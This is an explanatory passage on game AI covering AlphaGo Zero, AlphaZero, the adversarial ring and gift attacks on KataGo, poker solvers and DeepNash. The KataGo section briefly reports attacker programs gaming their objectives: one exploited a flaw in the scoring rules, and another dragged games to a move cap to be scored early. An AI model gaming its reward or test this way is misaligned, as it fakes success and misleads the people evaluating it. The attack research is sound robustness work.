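| B | 0.10 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.3 × 8 / 25 = 0.096 | 0.196 |
| C | −0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 8 / 2 = 0.40 | 0.35 |

The next simulation tries C, although C has the worst average, because the search has tried it only once. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. If the new value for C is −0.35, its average falls to −0.20 and its total to about 0.07, so the search returns to A. A new value of 0.35 would instead raise the average to 0.15 and the total to about 0.42, and the search would try C again.

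A low probability therefore can delay a move for a long time but does not rule it out. For an untried move with a probability of one in 10,000, and with c still at 1, the bonus is 0.004 after 1,600 simulations and reaches 0.1 after a million. AlphaGo used an almost identical formula. Its search was large enough to find move 37, but it could still overlook a strong reply to a move that the policy network rated very unlikely.

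In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. At full strength, it played the move that its simulations had visited most often.

### The training loop

The visits usually point to better moves than the network's first guess, because they include the results of looking ahead. Training uses this difference to improve the network, in four steps that ran side by side:

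1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. For every position, the program stores π, the share of simulations that went to each move.
2. When a game ends, the program applies the rules to find the winner. It then labels every position in the game with z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. Training draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
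4. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55 per cent of them, it replaces the best one and generates the next games.

Step 3 works by reducing a loss function, a number that measures how far off the network's outputs are:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. The third discourages large values in θ, the network's adjustable numbers, and its weight k is only 0.0001.

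For example, suppose the network gave the three moves above probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and gave the position a value v of 0.2. The search then spent 75 per cent of its simulations on A, 18.75 per cent on B and 6.25 per cent on C, and the player to move won the game. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is about 0.75. Training raises v towards 1 and the probability of A towards 0.75. If the player had lost, the first term would have been (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training would have lowered v.

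The team added the randomness that Tesauro had thought necessary. For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, the program picked moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited them, so it did not always play the most-visited move. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of every search, so every legal move had some chance of being tried.

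### Where the rule for winning enters

In step 2, the program labels each finished game by applying the rule for winning, so no person has to judge it. The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. At one minute per game, a person would have needed more than nine years without a break to judge them all.

These labels are crude because every position in which the eventual winner was to move gets a 1, even if that player was in a bad position and won only through the opponent's later blunder. Such errors largely average out over millions of games. The labels also don't directly show which moves were good. That information comes from π, which the search produces, so the network gets a separate training target for each move instead of one result for the whole game. The search uses the rules to work out which positions can follow and to score any line that reaches the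 end. The rule for winning is also used in step 4 to determine which of two networks is stronger.

The team had to choose an exact scoring rule that a computer could apply. Human players stop when they agree on which stones would be captured, but a half-trained program may stop long before the borders are settled, when the usual scoring rules give no definite result. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone left on the board as alive and so give a score for any final position. Its matches used Chinese rules, so the win condition differed slightly between training and matches.

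Some labels came from the program's own search rather than from the rules. To save computing time, the program resigned games that its search rated as clearly lost. The team made it play a tenth of its games to the end regardless, and used these to keep the share of resigned games that it could have won below 5 per cent.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, using four of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same basic design, but its training had started from human games and it used some hand-designed features.

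Silver and colleagues also tested how much human games would have helped. They trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It chose the professional's move in 54.3 per cent of test positions, compared with 49 per cent for AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. The human games it trained on came from amateurs on an online server, so the result doesn't show what a similar number of professional games would have done.

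Besides the win condition, AlphaGo Zero's strength depended on search and network design. Without search, the fully trained network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. With search, it reached 5,185. Networks trained on identical games differed by about 600 rating points depending on whether they used a newer type of layer, and by about 600 more depending on whether one network or two produced the probabilities and the value. Earlier self-play programs had the same rule for winning and the same automatic labels, but they lacked these designs and AlphaGo Zero's computing power.

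### AlphaZero and the argument over Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied the method to chess, shogi and Go. The new program, AlphaZero, received the rules of each game and started from random play. It trained separately for each game and reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours. About 5,000 of Google's chips generated the self-play games. DeepMind then played AlphaZero against the chess engine Stockfish, the shogi program Elmo and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, with 100 games against each.

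| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | 0 | 40 |

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play* reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero made up the difference by concentrating on more promising lines.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not choose when to spend longer on a move, a feature its developers had put much work into. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing its calculations, very little for 64 processor threads. It had no library of openings, and the version was about a year old. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, which made it hard to say what equal conditions would have been. DeepMind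 had also released only ten of the games.

In December 2018 DeepMind published the results of a longer match that addressed most of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and a database of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also won shorter matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening library. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's lead was about 100 rating points in the first match and about 50 in the long one. The conditions of the first match may not explain all of this difference, because draws are more common when programs have more time.

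DeepMind ran both matches internally. Independent evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, a free program that volunteers built on the published method. In 2019 it beat Stockfish 53½–46½ in the final of the main computer chess championship. DeepMind later used the AlphaZero method in AlphaProof, a system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean.

### How people have played since

Free programs as strong as AlphaGo appeared from 2017, and professionals began to study with them. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move improved or harmed the player's chances compared with the program's own choice. According to Scientific American, the quality of human moves had stayed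 roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after 2016 and 2017. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Their new moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards new moves were associated with better decisions.

A measure like this rewards agreement with the program, so professionals could improve their scores by memorising its moves. There is some evidence that it also tracks success against people. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) used a similar measure on about a million moves and found that the average gap between a player's move and the program's choice was 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the variation between moves.

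Copying is easiest in the opening. Choi, Kang and colleagues (*The dual edges of AI*, 2025) looked at the first eight moves in each corner of the board in professional games from 2003 to 2021. For years the four most common sequences made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total, but their share rose to 37 per cent after the first strong program became public in February 2017. One sequence that professionals had almost never played soon accounted for 18.7 per cent. The best players converged on the same sequences more than the weakest professionals did. They also spent less time on these sequences and more on later stages, which they could not prepare in advance.

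Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a much weaker effect in 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018 but was soon changing no faster than before AlphaGo. His main measure covers the first two moves of each game, but the rate of change in moves three to five spiked and fell back in a similar way. Choi and colleagues looked at longer sequences within each corner, which can change while the first few moves of the game stay the same. Beheim's longer record also shows that variety in the first two moves reached low points in 1996 and 2012, before programs could have caused them.

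Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, regards Go as an art that imitation has destroyed. It also reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, chooses the same move as AI a little over 37 per cent of the time. Some of his other moves may be about as good as the AI's.

The middle of the game has changed as well. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They repeatedly placed an extra stone at random and had the program KataGo estimate how control of each area shifted. Areas that shifted together counted as linked. Since 2016 professionals have kept more of these linked fights open, about as many as a strong program does. But the rise began around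 2008, when Monte Carlo programs were still far weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation. People still find such positions hard. In evenly balanced games, their error rate climbs steadily through the late middle game as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate stays low.

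## How top Go programs were beaten by a weak strategy

Many professional Go players study with KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. From 2022, a group of researchers trained programs that played like beginners but beat KataGo in most of their games.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

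In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman with more than 128 simulations per move. With 512 simulations, its estimated rating is over 600 points above the top-ranked human's.

The attacking program had a much smaller neural network, which started from random play. It trained in nearly the same way as AlphaZero, but against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. Training used only the attacker's moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker used KataGo's own network in its search to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run the network on any position, but not access to the numbers inside it.

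A program that plays at random loses every game to KataGo and has little to learn from. The researchers therefore started the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo that did not search. Whenever the attacker won more than a set share of its games, they matched it against a stronger version or let KataGo search more, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first successful attacker exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the large areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules the attacker's stones counted as alive, so KataGo got no points for the areas around them. Human players would have agreed that those stones were dead, and KataGo would have won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under such rules and that they had switched off its features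 for human-style scoring. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, but it failed once KataGo used at least 32 simulations.

The researchers then changed KataGo's code to stop it from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new attacker, trained the same way against the repaired program, found a different strategy that also worked against deep search.

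### The ring of stones

The new attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead in an area where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of stones. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, fills the last empty points next to it and captures the whole ring. KataGo could usually prevent this by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances was above 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker set up its inner group from move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that the researchers think even a person with a few months' experience might have found. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimate stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

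To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information from all the group's stones, including how many empty points lie next to them. Wu has suggested that in a ring, this information may travel all the way round without the network detecting that it has come back to the start. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, enough to break the ring but not to change the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This shows that the ring itself causes the error, but not that Wu's explanation is right.

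### Strong against KataGo, weak against people

When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, well into the superhuman range, the ring attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. It won 82 per cent when KataGo ran a million simulations per move and 72 per cent when it ran ten million.

The researchers also let the public play the attacker on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can represent this loop, because under Elo the higher-rated player is always the favorite. The estimates of KataGo's strength above have the same limitation because they chain results between different programs.

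The attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either program. Those win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People could use the strategy much more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* describes him as one level below the top amateur rank and quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult" to learn. He won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo, then the strongest program available on KGS. He also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations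 per move. Others have since used the method to beat several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public.

### What self-play had missed

KataGo's win condition was exact, so every training game had a correctly labelled winner. But these labels could only correct the network's mistakes about positions that came up in its games, and large rings of stones are very rare in normal play.

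Self-play gave KataGo little reason to create rings. Its opponent was a copy with the same blind spot, so neither side could detect that surrounding a ring might win. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues suspect that playing a single opponent of identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration. Tesauro had a similar worry about self-play in games without dice. Designers add randomness to self-play, but it evidently did not produce enough rings for KataGo to learn to judge them.

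### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network. Using a slightly different ring, the attacker won 47 per cent of games even when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations.

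They thought that much more of this training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues tested later networks and found new attacks on each. Against the version from December 2023, one attacker used another kind of ring and a second used what the researchers call the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

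While training the gift attacker, the researchers stopped games after 900 moves and picked the winner from the board as it stood. The attacker learned to drag games out to this limit, and the researchers worried that it might win this way from positions it would lose if play continued. When they began counting games that reached the limit as losses for the attacker, the share of such games fell from 59 per cent to 22 per cent. A heavier penalty reduced it to zero.

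Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91 per cent to zero, and the ring attacker's fell from 65 per cent to 3 per cent. But further training of an earlier attacker produced another ring attacker that won 75 per cent of its games. This extra training took 293 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics chip common in AI research. The attack on the May 2023 network had taken 1,155 such days of extra training, so more than a year of repairs had not clearly increased the computing needed for a new attack.

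Tseng and colleagues tried two defences of their own. One used nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but lost most of its games to a ninth attacker.

The other defence was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might lead it to evaluate large groups by local features. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 simulations per move. A ring attacker still beat it, so convolution can't be the only cause.

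The table gives the win rates that Tseng and colleagues report, including some from the earlier study. The last column compares the amounts of computing used to train the attacker and its opponent.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Ring | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% | 13% |
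| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | Ring | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

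The figure of 467 per cent is high because the researchers trained the transformer program only briefly, not because the program was especially resistant to attack. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, so the win rates above may not hold for later versions of KataGo.

### Do limited access and more search solve the problem?

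The attackers had advantages that an ordinary opponent lacks. The original ring attacker played about a million training games against copies of KataGo that did not learn from their losses, and it could consult KataGo's network throughout. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness in the roughly three years that people had been using KataGo, which suggests that it is hard to find without such access.

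Using the strategy takes much less than finding it. Pelrine needed only records of the attacker's games, and the players who beat FineArt had no access to its network. Even finding it took little computing compared with training KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated that the attacker's full training used 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's, a figure Tseng and colleagues later revised to 10 per cent. By the earlier estimate, an attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing already won 65 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

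More search helps KataGo. When the undefended network ran ten million simulations per move instead of 4,096, the attacker's win rate fell from 97 to 72 per cent. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 50 games, but the drop is too large to be chance. However, a single move with ten million simulations takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo more simulations in positions where it had gone wrong. In eight of ten positions that it had misplayed with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move with 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion. The attacker had adapted to deeper search by setting its traps earlier. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less.

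Search works better when combined with other defences, at least against some attacks. One new attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round version of KataGo when KataGo ran 512 simulations, but only 4 per cent when it ran 4,096. The ninth-round attacker, which had trained for longer, still won 42 per cent when KataGo ran 65,536.

### Average strength did not carry over to the worst case

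These win rates put a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play by both gives each an average of 0.5. The undefended KataGo won 2.7 per cent of its games against the ring attacker at 4,096 simulations, so its exploitability was at least

0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473

A player who resigned every game on the first move would score 0.5 on this measure, the maximum exploitability. A program hundreds of rating points above the best human was almost as exploitable. Even with ten million simulations, the bound was 0.5 − 0.28 = 0.22.

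KataGo is therefore superhuman against ordinary play, but the versions tested were not superhuman against an opponent who knew their weakness. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a program must not lose games that an ordinary human could have won by taking over at the right moment. None of the programs given defenses against these attacks met it, because amateurs can answer the attacks correctly almost every time.

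A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has a huge number of faults or just one or two that more training could remove. Most of the reliable attacks found so far use rings, which suggests that a single badly learned concept causes much of the problem. The gift attack does not involve a ring, so KataGo has at least one other fault.

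## Poker and Stratego: games with hidden information

The rule for winning a hand of poker is as clear as the rule for winning at Go. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up in stages, with four rounds of betting. A player can fold, match the current bet or raise it. The pot goes to the last player left in the hand or, if several remain, to the one with the best five-card combination.

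A single result is weaker evidence of skill in poker than in Go. A beginner will almost never beat a champion at Go, but can easily win a hand of poker with good cards. Showing that a poker program is superhuman therefore requires averaging its results over thousands of hands, or calculating how much the best possible opponent could win against it.

### Why ordinary search fails

A chess program can give each position a value and pick the move that leads to the best one. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, use rock, paper, scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. Player 1 chooses first in secret, then player 2 chooses. Suppose player 1 searches one move ahead and assumes that player 2 will choose each option a third of the time, which is perfect play. Rock, paper and scissors all have a value of zero, so the search could pick rock every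 time. But an opponent who notices will switch to paper, and rock is then worth −1. The position after "rock" has no fixed value because it depends on how often player 1 chooses rock.

Bluffing has the same structure. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, a player bets another 100 in the last round, and the opponent's hand can beat only a bluff. Calling costs 100 chips if the bet is honest and wins 200 if it is a bluff. If a share p of the player's bets are bluffs, the opponent's average gain from calling is

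200p − 100(1 − p) = 300p − 100

which is zero when p is one third. If the player bluffs more often than that, the opponent should always call. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold, and the player's strong hands win nothing extra. The right way to play a weak hand therefore depends on how the same player would have bet with a strong one. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), Brown and Sandholm put this more generally: the best strategy for one situation may depend on what the player would do in situations that never came up.

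### Nash equilibrium

A program for such games needs a complete strategy, which gives the probability of each action in every situation the player could face. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let u(s, t) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy s and the second uses t. In a Nash equilibrium each strategy is a best reply to the other, so s* and t* form one if, for every s and t,

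u(s, t*) ≤ u(s*, t*) ≤ u(s*, t)

The right-hand inequality also means that a player who uses s* is guaranteed at least u(s*, t*) on average, whatever the opponent does. This number is the same for every equilibrium and is called the value of the game.

In two-player poker, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, as long as the players alternate seats, because some seats are better than others. That player can also win without studying the opponent, because many actions lose money against an equilibrium strategy and the opponent will sometimes choose them. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose the three moves equally often at random, and every reply to it breaks even on average.

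### Learning from regret

Programs find approximate equilibria with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). According to Brown and Sandholm, every competitive hold'em program for at least six years before 2019 used some version of it. CFR usually chooses actions by a rule called regret matching. The regret for an action is how much more a player would have scored by always choosing that action than by playing as it did. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret.

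Suppose two copies of a program play rock, paper, scissors and both start with rock. After each round, each copy works out what every option would have scored on average against the other's current strategy. Because the copies always have the same strategy, each scores zero on average, so the regret for an option changes by that option's average score. The numbers in each cell are for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

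| Round | Probabilities used | Payoff of each option | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, −½, ½ | −2, ½, 1½ |
| 5 | 0, ¼, ¾ | ½, −¾, ¼ | −1½, −¼, 1¾ |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 0 | −½, −1¼, 1¾ |

Paper would have won round 1, so both copies switch to paper. Scissors would have won rounds 2 and 3, so by round 4 the regret for scissors equals the regret for paper, and the copies play each move half the time. By round 6 they play only scissors, and the regret for rock is rising.

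The strategy keeps circling like this, but its average across all rounds approaches a third for each option. After one round the average is all rock, with an exploitability of 1. After six it is 16.7 per cent rock, 45.8 per cent paper and 37.5 per cent scissors, with an exploitability of 0.29, which equals the largest total regret, 1.75, divided by six. The two match because an option's average winnings against the past strategies equal its winnings against their average. Regret matching guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the exploitability of the average does too.

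CFR applies this rule at every decision point in a game. In poker, a decision point is what a player knows: the private cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. The program plays a hand against itself, then goes back through one player's decisions and calculates what the other actions would have earned, which it can do because it has both players' strategies. As in AlphaZero's training, all the feedback comes from the rules of the game. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium.

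### Cepheus and limit hold'em

Two-player limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. Its rules fix the size of bets and the number of raises. In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta, where Chinook was developed, announced that its program Cepheus had "essentially" solved the game. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the details. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁷ states, fewer than checkers, but it was harder for computers. A program first won a meaningful match against poker professionals 17 years after Chinook first beat Tinsley in a game.

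Cepheus used a variant called CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero. With CFR+, rock's regret in the table above would not have had to climb back from −2 before the copies tried rock again. Compression reduced the storage the calculation needed from 262 terabytes to less than 11, spread over 200 computers.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb, while a player who folds every hand loses 750. To decide whether this was close enough to zero, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck could hide an advantage of up to

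1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds per hand

or about 1 mbb. With a smaller advantage, even the perfect opponent would have at least a 1 in 20 chance of finishing a lifetime of play behind.

Like the solution of checkers, this result covers every possible opponent, including those who know the program's strategy, but it is a very close approximation rather than an exact solution. It also proved that the dealer has a substantial advantage, as players had long believed.

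### Libratus and no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The two-player game has so many decision points that no computer could visit them all. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play it.

Libratus first used CFR to solve a simplified game that allowed only certain bet sizes and, in the later rounds, treated similar hands as identical. The solution, called the blueprint, served as a rough strategy for the full game. When a hand reached the third betting round, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of it. This form of search could have created new weaknesses, so the calculation let a simulated opponent choose, for each possible hand, between playing on against the new strategy and taking what that hand would have earned against the blueprint. The new strategy therefore had to be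 about as good as the blueprint against every hand.

Brown and Sandholm compared this with a simpler method that assumes the opponent will stick to the blueprint. In one small poker game, the blueprint had an exploitability of 41 mbb. The safer method reduced it to about 10, while the simpler one raised it to 397. Both methods reduced exploitability in two other games, and the simpler one did better in one of them, though it came with no guarantee.

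The search made Libratus much stronger in ordinary play as well. Using only the blueprint, it lost to the best earlier program by 8 mbb (margin of error 15), but with search it won by 63 mbb (margin of error 28).

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The players split $200,000 according to how well they did against Libratus. Each night the program calculated responses for up to three bet sizes that the players had used often and its blueprint strategy did not cover, so the players' search for weaknesses guided its repairs.

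Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. With a big blind of $100, that is $14.72 per hand, or 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb). It also beat each of the four professionals individually.

To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the professionals. Carnegie Mellon University explained before the match that each player in a pair would receive the cards Libratus held against the other, so if Libratus got better cards at one table, the human got them at the other. Treating the hands as independent, Brown and Sandholm calculate a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that a player no better than its opponents would do this well about once in 5,000 matches. The hands weren't exactly independent, because both sides changed their play during the match, but the margin is large enough that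 this hardly matters.

Playing so many hands was essential. The p-value implies a standard error, the typical size of the error due to luck, of about 40 mbb. Over 10,000 hands, it would have been about 140 mbb, nearly as large as the winning margin.

### Pluribus and the problem of six players

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player no-limit hold'em, where playing a Nash equilibrium no longer protects a player from losing. In a two-player game, whatever one player loses by a mistake goes to the other, but with six players, one opponent's mistake can benefit another opponent at the equilibrium player's expense.

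Choosing which equilibrium to play is also a problem. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes a spot in it, the players will probably end up unevenly spaced. This problem can't arise in a two-player zero-sum game, because if the players choose their strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium together.

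Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up the theoretical goal and aimed for a program that consistently beat professionals. They computed a blueprint with CFR, although CFR isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players. The Pluribus blueprint took eight days on one server, or 12,400 core-hours, at an estimated cost of $144. Libratus had needed about 15 million core-hours.

Much of the saving came from not having to search to the end of the hand. Where its search stops, Pluribus lets each simulated player choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand, rather than giving the position a fixed value. This avoids the mistake in the rock, paper, scissors example, because a lopsided strategy, such as always choosing rock, scores badly when the simulated opponents can adapt to it.

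*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes two tests of Pluribus in 2019. In one, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five humans at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million. In the other, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, which could not cooperate with each other.

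Ten thousand hands would normally be too few, so the researchers used AIVAT, a method that removes part of the luck from each result. Whenever chance or Pluribus's own random choice determined what happened next, it adjusted the score:

adjusted result = actual result − estimated value of what happened + average estimated value of everything that could have happened

Suppose Pluribus bets or checks with equal probability, and its estimated gain is 4 chips after a bet and 0 after a check, an average of 2. If it bets and goes on to win 10 chips, the adjusted result is 10 − 4 + 2 = 8. After a check, the adjustment would have added 2 chips instead of subtracting 2. The adjustments average to zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favour either side, but good estimates remove more of the luck.

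AIVAT also averages over the other hands that Pluribus might have held. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) notes that this is legitimate because the other players could not see Pluribus's cards and would have acted the same way whatever cards it held. *AIVAT* (2016), which introduced the method, found that it cut the standard deviation to a third, so a match needed only a tenth as many hands. With it, DeepStack's developers got statistically significant results against individual players after a few hours of play each.

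Against five humans, Pluribus won 47.7 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown told Science News (*Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*) that elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by roughly this much. In the other test, two humans each played against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32.7 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 14.9. The researchers also replayed each of these hands with a sixth copy in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's.

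The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. The p-values were 0.028 and 0.014, both from one-tailed tests, which assess only whether Pluribus was better. A two-tailed test of the first result would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05 for significance. The five-human test also ran 13 hands over its planned length. Counting them would have raised the average from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb, so a few hands could still shift the result noticeably, even after the adjustment for luck. But the two tests used different hands and both favored Pluribus, which makes luck a less likely explanation for both results.

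### Stratego and DeepNash

In Stratego each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players see where the opposing pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal theirs, and usually the lower-ranked one comes off the board. A hold'em player can have 1,326 starting hands, few enough for a program to calculate what to do with each, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. According to DeepMind (2022), games also often last hundreds of moves, which makes the poker methods impractical.

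DeepMind's program DeepNash did not use search. It trained a neural network by self-play, and the main difficulty was the circling shown in the rock, paper, scissors table. CFR avoids this by averaging all its past strategies, which is hard to do with a large neural network. DeepNash's training instead penalised the network for moving far from a reference strategy, so that learning settled on one strategy, then made that strategy the new reference and repeated the process.

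In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against people on the website Gravon and reached third place in the site's ranking. Gizmodo's *DeepMind's New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in 'Stratego'* described the opponents as top human players. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, expected DeepNash to do very well at the world championship.

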